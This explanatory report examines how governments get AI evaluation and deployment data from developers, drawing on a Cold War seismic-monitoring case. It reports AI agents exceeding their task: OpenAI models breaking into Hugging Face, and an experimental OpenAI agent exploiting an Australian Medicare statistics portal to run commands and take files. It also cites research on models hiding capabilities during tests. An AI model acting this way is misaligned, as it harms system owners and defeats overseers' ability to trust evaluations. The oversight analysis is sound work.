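# How governments obtain oversight data from the private organisations that hold it, and what this means for AI developers

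## What it means for a government to depend on a private data holder

Governments sometimes have to judge a danger, a treaty or the state of an economy using data that only a private organisation has. Statistics offices, aviation regulators and arms-control negotiators faced this problem long before AI. Britain and the United States set up public bodies to test advanced AI systems in 2023, and have since faced the same problem with a handful of AI developers.

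A government official may have to assess whether an unreleased AI model could help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer holds the results of its own tests and the logs of what the model did when the company's engineers used it. The developer wants to start selling the model in a few weeks. It may let the official test the model, read some of the results, or do neither. No national law in the United States or Britain requires it to give the official access to the model.

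CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

### The terms

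A *data holder* is a private organisation that has data a government needs and cannot readily produce itself. Examples include the developer above and a payroll firm that serves thousands of employers and sees a hiring slump before the statistics office does. *Ground truth* is direct measurement that analysts use to calibrate indirect estimates of the same thing. For example, an instrument in the ground beside a nuclear explosion provides ground truth for estimating the size of later explosions from seismometers thousands of kilometres away.

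An AI developer holds several kinds of records. *Evaluation data* are the results, transcripts and methods from tests of models, including unreleased ones. An example is the full transcript of a model's attempts to break into a practice network, including the testers' instructions to it. *Deployment data* record how an AI system behaves and how people use it once it is running, inside the developer or with customers. An example is the log of every command that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) ran on a customer's server. *Usage data* are the deployment data that show who uses a system, for what and how much, such as a weekly count of the law firms that draft contracts with it.

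*Dependence* is a government's reliance on a holder's data. It increases when there are fewer substitutes for the data or when the supply is easier to stop. A ministry that can learn about a new model only from the model's developer, under an agreement the developer may end at any time, is about as dependent as it can be. In an *access-for-data bargain*, a government gives a holder something the holder wants in return for data or model access. In drug licensing, for example, a company gives the regulator its trial results in return for permission to sell the drug.

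### Access to a model and access to data

People use the word "access" both for access to a model, which lets a government run its own tests, and for access to data, which lets it read the company's records. This makes it easy to miss that a government can have plenty of one and almost none of the other.

Officials who can test a model choose the questions themselves. They can use classified material that they would never show a developer, and they see the raw answers. But they learn only about the version they received, on the tasks they thought of, in the time they had. If the developer has removed the safeguards, the test measures what the model can do, but not how well the commercial version's safeguards will hold. Tests also cannot show what has already happened elsewhere. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted in 2026 that a combination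 of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government laboratory with the same models could have found out whether they were capable of such a break-in, but an investigator needed OpenAI's logs to learn which agents did it and by what steps.

Records of an AI system's steps matter more as these systems take on longer tasks. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way. A tester who checks only the booking would pass the agent, because only the full record of its steps shows the mistake. A government can keep such records for its own tests, but agents carry out far more tasks for customers, and to get the records of those tasks it has to ask whoever runs the system.

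Data access has the opposite weakness, which is that the developer designed and ran the tests and, unless compelled otherwise, chooses which files to share. Those files may still cover months of tests, many versions of a model and a great many real users, which no public laboratory could reproduce.

Each kind of access also helps a government interpret what it learns from the other. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting a test result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was built. They also cite research in which experimenters prompted or trained models to hide particular capabilities during an evaluation. A government that tests a model without knowing how the developer trained it therefore cannot entirely rule out that the model underperformed. Conversely, a government that has run even a few tests of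 its own can check whether the developer's reported scores look plausible.

Some lawmakers have begun to treat access to models and information about them as distinct needs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and for the supply of safety evidence before release as separate gaps in British policy. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme that covers only model access, for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would require both. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to open covered models to the National Security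 Agency and hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

### Three routes into dependence

The data are often a by-product of a business. A payroll firm builds up a record of who has a job and at what wage in the course of paying people. Similarly, an AI developer logs its customers' requests to bill them and keep the service running. A government could survey the same customers, but the results would be late and incomplete. To collect the full data itself, the government would have to run a service that just as many people wanted to use.

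In other cases, only the holder has access to the place where the measurements must be made. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, got Soviet consent to put seismometers near the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, where the US government had no instruments. Similarly, an unreleased AI model can be tested only on the developer's own computers, which are closed to outsiders.

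When a data holder is based abroad, its home state may also have a say in whether a government gets access, as Britain found in 2026. In September, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Around the same time, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities had judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test leading models before release. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access, so it is unclear how much the institute had lost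 in between. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Finally, a government can become dependent by giving up its own capacity to measure, or by never building any. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave up some of its capacity when it delegated much of the checking of new aircraft to the manufacturers' own employees. In AI, governments mostly never built the capacity. In an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) puts the private share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80 percent and the share of new AI PhDs who go straight into companies at nearly 70 percent. The computing figure probably overstates the difficulty of building that capacity, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. The shortage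 of people looks like the harder constraint. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, judges US government capacity insufficient for extreme threats from frontier AI and proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own secure computing facilities.

The remedy depends on why the government relies on a private data holder. Money and time can rebuild a lost capacity, but they do little where the data are a by-product of someone else's business, and nothing where the holder controls access. The US road safety agency produces its own crash data because it has built the capacity to run crash tests and can test any car on the market. With AI developers, by contrast, all three reasons for dependence apply at once. The larger CAISI that the Federation of American Scientists wants would be better at testing the models it receives, but it still could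 not see developers' logs.

### Why distrust comes with dependence

A government that depends on a private data holder has, almost by definition, little other information to check the holder's answers against. Officials are therefore less able to notice errors and have to take more on trust, even though the holder has reasons to slant its answers.

A private data holder knows more than the government that depends on it. The Next Web contrasts CAISI's staff of fewer than 200 with companies that have tens of thousands of researchers, and expects the companies always to know more about their models than the evaluators do. "Always" may be too strong, but the gap seems unlikely to close soon. The holder also benefits when the data are interpreted favourably. Thurnherr and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever a company develops, runs or interprets tests of its own product, and they have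 the same concern about outside testing firms that need the company's repeat business. The conflict matters even if nobody lies, because a developer's staff can sincerely believe that their model is safe and still spend most of their effort on the tests it passes. Finally, the holder can stop cooperating. The Next Web describes the US testing agreements as commitments that companies can leave at any time, and notes that a company that found a dangerous capability could legally keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

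The data holder has its own reasons for suspicion, because a government can punish it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI throughout. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that in June the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected the company. Neither outlet reports that evaluation data played any part in these measures. Still, CAISI coordinates its methods and evaluations with the Department of Defense, and evaluators from across government may take part in its tests. A company in a dispute with one department therefore has little way of knowing who else will see a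 document it gives to another.

Governments can also leak the data they obtain. Thurnherr and colleagues note that access before release is more sensitive for companies than access afterwards, because they want to keep their intellectual property from competitors. Transcripts that show how to get dangerous help from a model would also do harm if they leaked.

A government can also favour a company's rival, or look as if it might. Government testers come from the same small pool of people as the companies' researchers. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new CAISI director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Officials worried about his loyalty to them, but a competitor of Anthropic's could just as reasonably have worried about a recent Anthropic employee reading its unreleased test results.

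These fears reinforce each other. A developer that expects punishment hands over less data. The official notices the gaps, suspects concealment and starts to talk about legal demands, so the developer's lawyers review the next batch more strictly.

Even so, developers have cooperated more than this account would suggest. By May 2026 five leading US developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to let CAISI test models before release. The Next Web attributes this to companies preferring voluntary testing to the legislation that might replace it. That seems right, but it means the government's access becomes less reliable as the threat of legislation weakens, and the June order expressly avoids creating any mandatory licence for new models.

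### The public bodies that ask for AI data

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It cannot compel developers to supply anything and works through voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it still relied on such agreements after it was renamed in autumn 2026.

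UK AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023, evaluates frontier models, before release where it can, and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. But in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

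The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike the other two, it has a means of compulsion, because the Commission can act through it to demand documents and model access from a provider and to fine a provider that refuses.

### The order of the work

A government that needs a private organisation's data first has to find out what data only that organisation has, because it can't ask for a record it doesn't know exists. It then chooses whether to ask for the data, buy them, bargain for them or demand them by law. Next, it has to settle the price and the terms, including what it may do with the data, because a holder that fears punishment will want this agreed before handing anything over. When the data arrive, officials have to check that they are true and that nothing important is missing. The government also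 needs a way to keep making decisions if the supply stops, and it has to start building this while the data are still coming in.

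## An early case: private seismic stations beside the Soviet nuclear test site

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country had to estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded outside the other's borders. After the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's estimates put some Soviet tests well above it.

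The treaty offered a way to check those estimates. Once both countries had ratified it, each would tell the other the yields of two tests in every geologically distinct testing area, and analysts could compare these with their own figures. But the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that a number of senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. These doubts helped delay approval, which left the government without data that would have improved its measurements. The two countries finally exchanged yields in June 1988, before the Senate had approved the treaty.

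Meanwhile, American scientists did get seismometers close to the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, under the agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Most accounts of the project come from people who took part in it or shared its aims. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who ran it, wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, and Paine also worked for NRDC.

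### From proposal to first station

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing in August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It argued mainly that nobody could verify a ban and that the country needed tests to be sure its weapons worked, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Arguments Against a Test Ban Fizzle*. Cochran set out to show that verification was possible. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed that American and Soviet scientists jointly run three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

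NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement six days later. In a 1987 talk, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran said that the Academy's vice president, Evgeny Velikhov, had by then obtained the Soviet government's approval for the basic idea. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran said that Velikhov had gone ahead without all the permissions he needed and never got them.

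Velikhov wanted the Americans back within about a month. NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the US government licensed the equipment for export in just over a week. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments. The joint team set up its first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July and had two more running by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The team's first scientific report, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), announced three similarly equipped stations for the area around the Nevada Test Site.

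Cochran wanted the stations to provide a working example of monitoring on Soviet soil. He did not claim that they were needed to detect Soviet tests. In the Los Angeles Times article *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification*, he said that existing stations outside the Soviet Union could already pick up small explosions. The data were more useful in the separate dispute over how large the Soviet tests had been.

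### Why Soviet tests looked too large

Analysts measured the P wave, the first wave to arrive from an explosion, which travels through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. They converted its amplitude into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. To get from magnitude to yield, they fitted a line to explosions whose yields they knew:

m = a + b log10(Y)

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants. American analysts based their line on US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Evernden and Marsh (1987) note that the United States had declassified enough yields to determine the relation accurately for Nevada. The analysts had no such yields for Kazakhstan, so they applied the Nevada line to Soviet tests and tried to correct for the difference in geology.

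The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The mantle under the Kazakh test site absorbs less, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal abroad than an equal explosion in Nevada. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter in a NATO volume on test monitoring, gives the difference as about 0.35 magnitude units, which means a P wave about 2.2 times as strong.

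The magnitude of a Kazakh test is therefore a + 0.35 + b log10(Y). An analyst who ignores the 0.35 and reads the yield off the Nevada line gets

estimated yield = true yield × 10^(0.35/b)

With b at 0.75, the multiplier is 10^0.467, or about 2.9. A lawful test of 150 kilotons reads as about 440.

The constants that the US government used were secret, but later published values give nearly the same answer. The National Academies cite m = 3.87 + 0.86 log10(Y) for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.77 log10(Y) for eastern Kazakhstan. On those figures, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.13, which corresponds to about 420 kilotons on the Nevada line. (Both lines describe tests below 150 kilotons, so the 420 is rough.)

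American officials had known about this kind of error since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT in Alaska, where the ground also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel unanimously accepted that estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

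If only half of the 0.35 units is corrected, the remaining 0.175 still inflates yield estimates by a factor of about 1.7. A 150-kiloton test would then be estimated at about 260 kilotons, and any test above about 88 kilotons would appear to break the treaty. More recordings from the same distant stations would not have corrected this error, because averaging reduces random scatter but not bias.

### What the Kazakh stations could measure

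The stations could measure the bias even while the Soviet Union was not testing, because the United States went on testing in Nevada and its government knew the yield of every shot. Waves from each shot reached both the Kazakh stations and well-calibrated stations elsewhere. All of these waves started through the same hot mantle under Nevada, so if the signal was stronger at the Kazakh stations than at the others, after adjusting for distance, the difference showed how little the ground under Kazakhstan weakened it.

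A P wave travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan loses the same share of its strength as one travelling the other way. Analysts could therefore use what they learned from American explosions to correct their estimates of Soviet ones. Cochran also described a less accurate check, in which stations in both countries recorded the same distant earthquake and seismologists compared the amplitudes.

The joint team later set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock transmitted seismic waves, as von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. A seismogram in *Physics Today* (1989) shows the ground motion 650 kilometres from a 10-ton chemical explosion.

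Before the new stations, American seismologists had no comparable data. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, their earlier regional recordings came from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the seismic waves had crossed tectonically active areas, which could seriously distort the results. The new stations gave them direct evidence about the rock under the Soviet test site, but Soviet officials prevented them from getting direct evidence about the yields of Soviet bombs.

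### The Soviet conditions

The project had powerful opponents in Moscow. *The Soviet-American Project on Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, a history in Russian by Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), reports that the Defence Ministry and the ministry that built the monitoring equipment both opposed any agreement with the United States on test monitoring. *An appreciation*, by von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), also describes strong opposition in the Politburo.

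When the Americans landed in Moscow in July 1986 with 20 tons of equipment, officials told them they had no permission to go to the test site area. Cochran resolved this by signing a memorandum with Velikhov, which said that the project could succeed without recording weapons tests. This made no practical difference at the time, because the Soviet testing moratorium was still in force.

Soviet testing resumed on 26 February 1987. From then on, a military official flew to each station a few days before a test, and the staff shut down and sealed the instruments. An official returned the day after the test so that the staff could switch the instruments back on. In April Cochran said that the stations had been off about half the time since testing resumed. He blamed the difficulty of getting his team back to three remote sites, and expected the stations to lose less time in future.

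Cochran argued that the shutdowns did no scientific harm, because he wanted to show that stations could detect secret tests, and a test the host had just announced did not need detecting. He also pointed out that NRDC was now getting advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never announced before. This is a fair defence of the demonstration, but the rule also removed close-range recordings of the kind of explosion whose yield was in dispute. Cochran himself had suggested in 1986 that the Soviets might not want Americans to measure their tests precisely.

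### CORRTEX and the visas

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yields of Soviet nuclear tests with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

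In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose the station sites around the Nevada Test Site. The administration held up their visas until after the planned departure date, then said they could see the proposed sites only if they first went to the test site and watched a nuclear explosion and a CORRTEX demonstration. If they declined, they could stay in the country for only seven days. The Soviet government would not let them attend the demonstration, so the two teams met in La Jolla, California, and picked the sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. The administration set the same terms in early 1987 for three seismologists whom NRDC had invited to work in the United States for two months. Soviet team members did not reach Nevada until 1988.

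Cochran said the administration was "afraid of scientific truth". Its officials gave other reasons for preferring CORRTEX, many of which van der Vink and Paine quote. Robert Barker, who led the American side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. He said a test of 300 to 450 kilotons would now matter militarily, because most Soviet long-range missile warheads had yields in the 500-kiloton range. He also said seismologists had "no empirical data, no hard data" behind their estimates of Soviet yields. The State Department predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock that American testers already knew. In 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the government wanted to verify Soviet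 compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so.

Some of this was sound. The NATO volume's chapter on yields says that even after seismologists had agreed on the bias, the scatter in magnitudes left a significant uncertainty, usually put at a factor of two, and gives this as the reason Washington asked for new treaty terms. But Burns called violations likely because compliance had not been proved, even though uncertainty about a measurement is not evidence of cheating. Barker's example also exaggerated the risk. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and a government planning to cheat could not rely on that happening.

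For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the CORRTEX estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method also needs weeks of preparation near the site of a test known in advance, so it cannot detect a secret one. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement. Administration witnesses called the study flawed, but supplied no technical evidence when the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for it.

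None of the officials' technical arguments explains why a seismologist had to watch a CORRTEX demonstration before visiting a station on open land in Nevada. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) argues that the administration was using the visas to press its main demand on testing, a new verification agreement for the 1974 treaty. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, gave some support to the suspicion of a political motive when he wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it would make a full test ban easier to hold off. Gaffney did not discuss the visas, but his account is better evidence than Cochran's because he was not a test-ban campaigner.

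### Help, criticism and official use

The US government had no single policy towards the project. Before going to Moscow, Cochran and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, briefed the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead. Whitehead replied with a short letter that asked DeWind to bear American policy in mind but did not tell him to cancel the trip. The government then quickly granted the export licence. By November 1986 NRDC was reporting "quiet encouragement and assistance" from inside the executive branch, while Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project in public. NRDC said it would be willing to hand the whole project over to the government.

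In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union to continue NRDC's work under government control. The White House rejected the idea the same year Barker complained about the lack of hard data. A year later, the administration told the House that the data were inadequate to support the claimed accuracy of seismic yield estimates. In the same answers, it said that setting up stations on Soviet soil to compare with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose".

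The project received federal money anyway. In April 1988 the Geological Survey and IRIS, a university consortium, started a joint seismic programme with the Soviet Academy, using the Scripps scientists who had run the stations for NRDC. According to Cochran's *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (1990), Congress paid for the American share by adding to the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paine, then on Senator Edward Kennedy's staff, had drafted the legislation that moved the project to government funding. IRIS's *Kazakhstan Natural Resources Defense Council Seismic Product* makes the 1987 recordings available to researchers.

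Under a second agreement with the Academy, NRDC began moving the stations to other parts of the Soviet Union in 1988. In 1990 Cochran told the Senate that they would run during all Soviet tests. The verification protocol that the two governments signed that year let the United States take seismic measurements at the Soviet stations at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk. The Arti and Obninsk stations had begun under NRDC's agreement.

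The US government also got its CORRTEX measurements. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. If both explosions were within the agreed range of 100 to 150 kilotons, the results matched the bias that seismologists had already estimated from a distance. The Washington Post, cited by van der Vink and Paine, reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, which may well be true, since readings slightly above the limit are within CORRTEX's stated error.

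The American government classified the yields, so outside scientists could not use the experiment to settle the argument. Cochran and other critics said Moscow did not object to publication. A former American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed to release the data.

### What the project changed

The clearest effect was on monitoring inside the Soviet Union. NRDC had shown that the Soviet government would accept American instruments on its territory, and van der Vink and Paine write that IRIS recognised this and then negotiated its own agreement. The same American scientists and some of the same stations then became part of a government programme and, in 1990, of a treaty protocol. This might have happened without NRDC. In 1979 the Soviets had accepted an American proposal for a station at Obninsk, and it was Washington that withdrew, because of new export controls after the Soviet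 invasion of Afghanistan. But nothing came of the proposal for the next seven years.

The project probably also influenced Congress, though the evidence for this comes mainly from its supporters. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on the House floor, and the House voted the same day for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests. Negotiators dropped the measure when they reconciled the House and Senate bills. Congress did not force an end to testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

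It is harder to credit the project with correcting the yield estimates. The Air Force panel had accepted the need for a correction nine years earlier. According to the NATO volume, most seismologists came to accept a figure of 0.3 to 0.4 units after papers by Otto Nuttli. He published them in 1986, when the Kazakh stations had barely started work, and used a different seismic wave that travels through the Earth's crust and is much less sensitive to the rock under a test site. In 1987 Cochran claimed only that a preliminary analysis of the project's data was consistent with Soviet compliance.

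The Joint Verification Experiment also had origins apart from the NRDC project. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed anything, and the experiment gave his administration the measurements it had been asking for. One Soviet official later told Paine that Moscow's negotiators had gone along with the Americans on testing to avoid endangering agreements on strategic and conventional weapons. Amramina and Pilipenko say that the NRDC project got the deadlocked talks moving. The project may have made both governments more comfortable with visiting scientists, but the order of events does not show that it did more.

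### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like NRDC in 1986, an AI developer today has access that the government lacks and can help the government interpret its own measurements. CAISI can test a model on hacking exercises, but to judge how dangerous the model would be in use, it has to know how scores relate to what models do on real networks. Officials might work out this relation from one company's models and apply it to another's. If the second company's customers give its models better tools, every estimate may be too low by a similar amount, and running more exercises will not reveal the error. Deployment data could reveal it, much as the Kazakh recordings revealed the effect of the rock.

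Soviet officials let the stations record almost anything except Soviet tests. An AI developer could similarly share most of its logs but withhold those from the weeks when something went wrong. American officials tied a routine scientific visit to an unrelated negotiating aim, which delayed Soviet participation in Nevada by two years. A government that ties a request for test results to its wider disputes with a company risks a similar delay.

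Calibration would not last as long with AI, however. The mantle under Kazakhstan will be much the same in a thousand years, so seismologists could use one good measurement of the bias to reinterpret every past and future nuclear test at the site. AI developers replace their models within months, and a relation between test scores and real behaviour that held for one model may not hold for its successor.

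The most serious flaw in the comparison is that an AI developer holds data about its own products, whereas NRDC was monitoring someone else's conduct. NRDC was hardly neutral, since it wanted a test ban and needed Soviet goodwill to keep its stations, but it had no nuclear tests of its own to hide. A developer both holds the data, as NRDC did, and is the party under suspicion, as the Soviet military was. An outside testing group that a developer lets into its systems is closer to NRDC, provided that it does not need the developer's money.

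Missing data was also much easier to notice in Kazakhstan than it is in an AI developer's records. American scientists helped run the stations and knew when the instruments were off, because a military official had come to have them sealed. Stations in other countries recorded the same Nevada nuclear tests and earthquakes, so an altered recording would have stood out. If an AI developer leaves a transcript out of the files it hands over, the official who reads them may have no way of knowing that it existed.

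## Listing what only the AI developer can see

An official can spot a missing record more easily after working out which records a developer ought to have. That list should start from the decision the government has to make. A request for "all safety data" leaves the developer to choose what counts as safety data, and it could bury a small public team in transcripts. For each decision, the official writes down four things:

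1. The decision and its deadline. For example, a minister has to decide whether to tell power companies to strengthen their defences before a new model goes on sale next month.
2. The quantity the decision turns on. Here it is how often the model, with its safeguards removed, can break into a realistic copy of a power company's network.
3. Who can measure that quantity. The developer can, and CAISI or UK AISI could if the developer gave them the model.
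4. The best substitute, and how wrong it might be. Officials could test the developer's previous model, which is already on sale. The error is however much the new model has improved.

The error matters only if it could change the decision. The 1.7-fold error in American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests mattered near the 150-kiloton limit, but a 20-kiloton test mistaken for one of 34 kilotons would still have been far below it. Similarly, if the previous AI model already breaks into the practice network most of the time, the minister should warn the power companies now, without waiting for the new model's results. If the previous model nearly always fails, the minister cannot decide from its results, and the government needs the developer's results for the new model.

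Applied to six kinds of data that AI developers hold, the exercise gives this inventory:

| Data | Decision, and the quantity it turns on | Who can measure it | What a government can find out alone | Error in the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results on unreleased models | Whether to prepare defences before release: success rate on dangerous tasks | The developer; a public testing body if it gets the model | How well models already on sale perform | Misses whatever the new model has gained |
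| Records of models used inside the company | Whether internal use needs supervision: which models run, with what permissions | The developer | What the company announces, what staff disclose, and traces on outside systems | Silence may mean no risky use or no disclosure |
| Performance of safeguards | Whether a product is safe enough to stay on sale: share of harmful requests that get through | The developer for real traffic; anyone with an account for test attacks | Which attacks work on the public version | Does not show how often real users succeed |
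| Incident logs | Whom to warn and what to repair: what an agent did, and where | The developer; victims, for their own systems | What the logs of government systems contain | Misses intrusions that nobody noticed, and may not identify the agent |
| Usage data | Where to expect effects on jobs: how much people use AI, and for which tasks | Each developer, for its own users | What firms and workers answer in surveys | Says little about the amount of use; respondents may not know |
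| Automation of AI research | How soon to expect much stronger models: share of the research that AI does | The developer | Release dates, hiring and public test scores | None of these measures how the company does its research |

A government can learn a fair amount on its own about safeguards and usage, because anyone can open an account and statisticians can survey customers. It can learn least about the models a company uses internally and how far the company has automated its research.

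### Models used only inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system already does useful work, such as writing code or analysing experiments. When a company sells a model, regulators also hear about it from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors. Internal use produces none of these reports, so regulators cannot reliably tell which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

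The internal versions may also be more dangerous. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. They may let an internal system change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot could do. Officials who test the commercial version therefore learn little about the risks of the internal one. Test results also go out of date faster inside the company, because engineers can keep retraining a system and connecting it to others when no customers need a stable version.

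Kwon and Casper describe the regulator's position as circular, because the regulator needs information to oversee developers but can compel them to provide it only through oversight. They found versions of this problem in the EU's rules, in state laws in California and New York, and in a bill before the US Congress. Under the bill, regulators could request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

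The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The contrast in access is fair, but reactor inspectors also know which gauges to read. Nobody has settled what the equivalent readings would be for a company's internal AI systems.

An official can infer some of the records an AI developer holds from how such a company must work. It has to allocate computing power, decide which staff and systems may use each model, and keep track of versions, so it almost certainly has records of all three. The official could start by asking for a list of every model in regular internal use, with the date its use began, its permissions, the safeguards removed and the tests completed. Such a list would reveal few trade secrets and show which detailed records are worth requesting.

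Internal systems are sometimes visible from outside, however. An agent with internet access can leave traces on other people's computers, as one did in Australia in June 2026.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia) an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that gives researchers aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on the website's server, retrieved internal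 files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI's review found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed.

Emails and text messages that the Australian government later gave to parliament show when most of what followed happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is the source for the dates below, which are in Australian time, and the delays are calculated from them.

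| Step | Dates | Delay | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days | OpenAI, by monitoring its agents as they ran; Services Australia, by spotting the intrusion on its own server |
| From the internal record to an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI, by sending a provisional warning |
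| From the email to somebody reading it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | OpenAI, by contacting officials directly; Services Australia, by checking the inbox more often |
| From reading the email to confirming the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, by starting to check it over the weekend |
| From confirmation to the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Services Australia, with a rule for passing such reports upwards |

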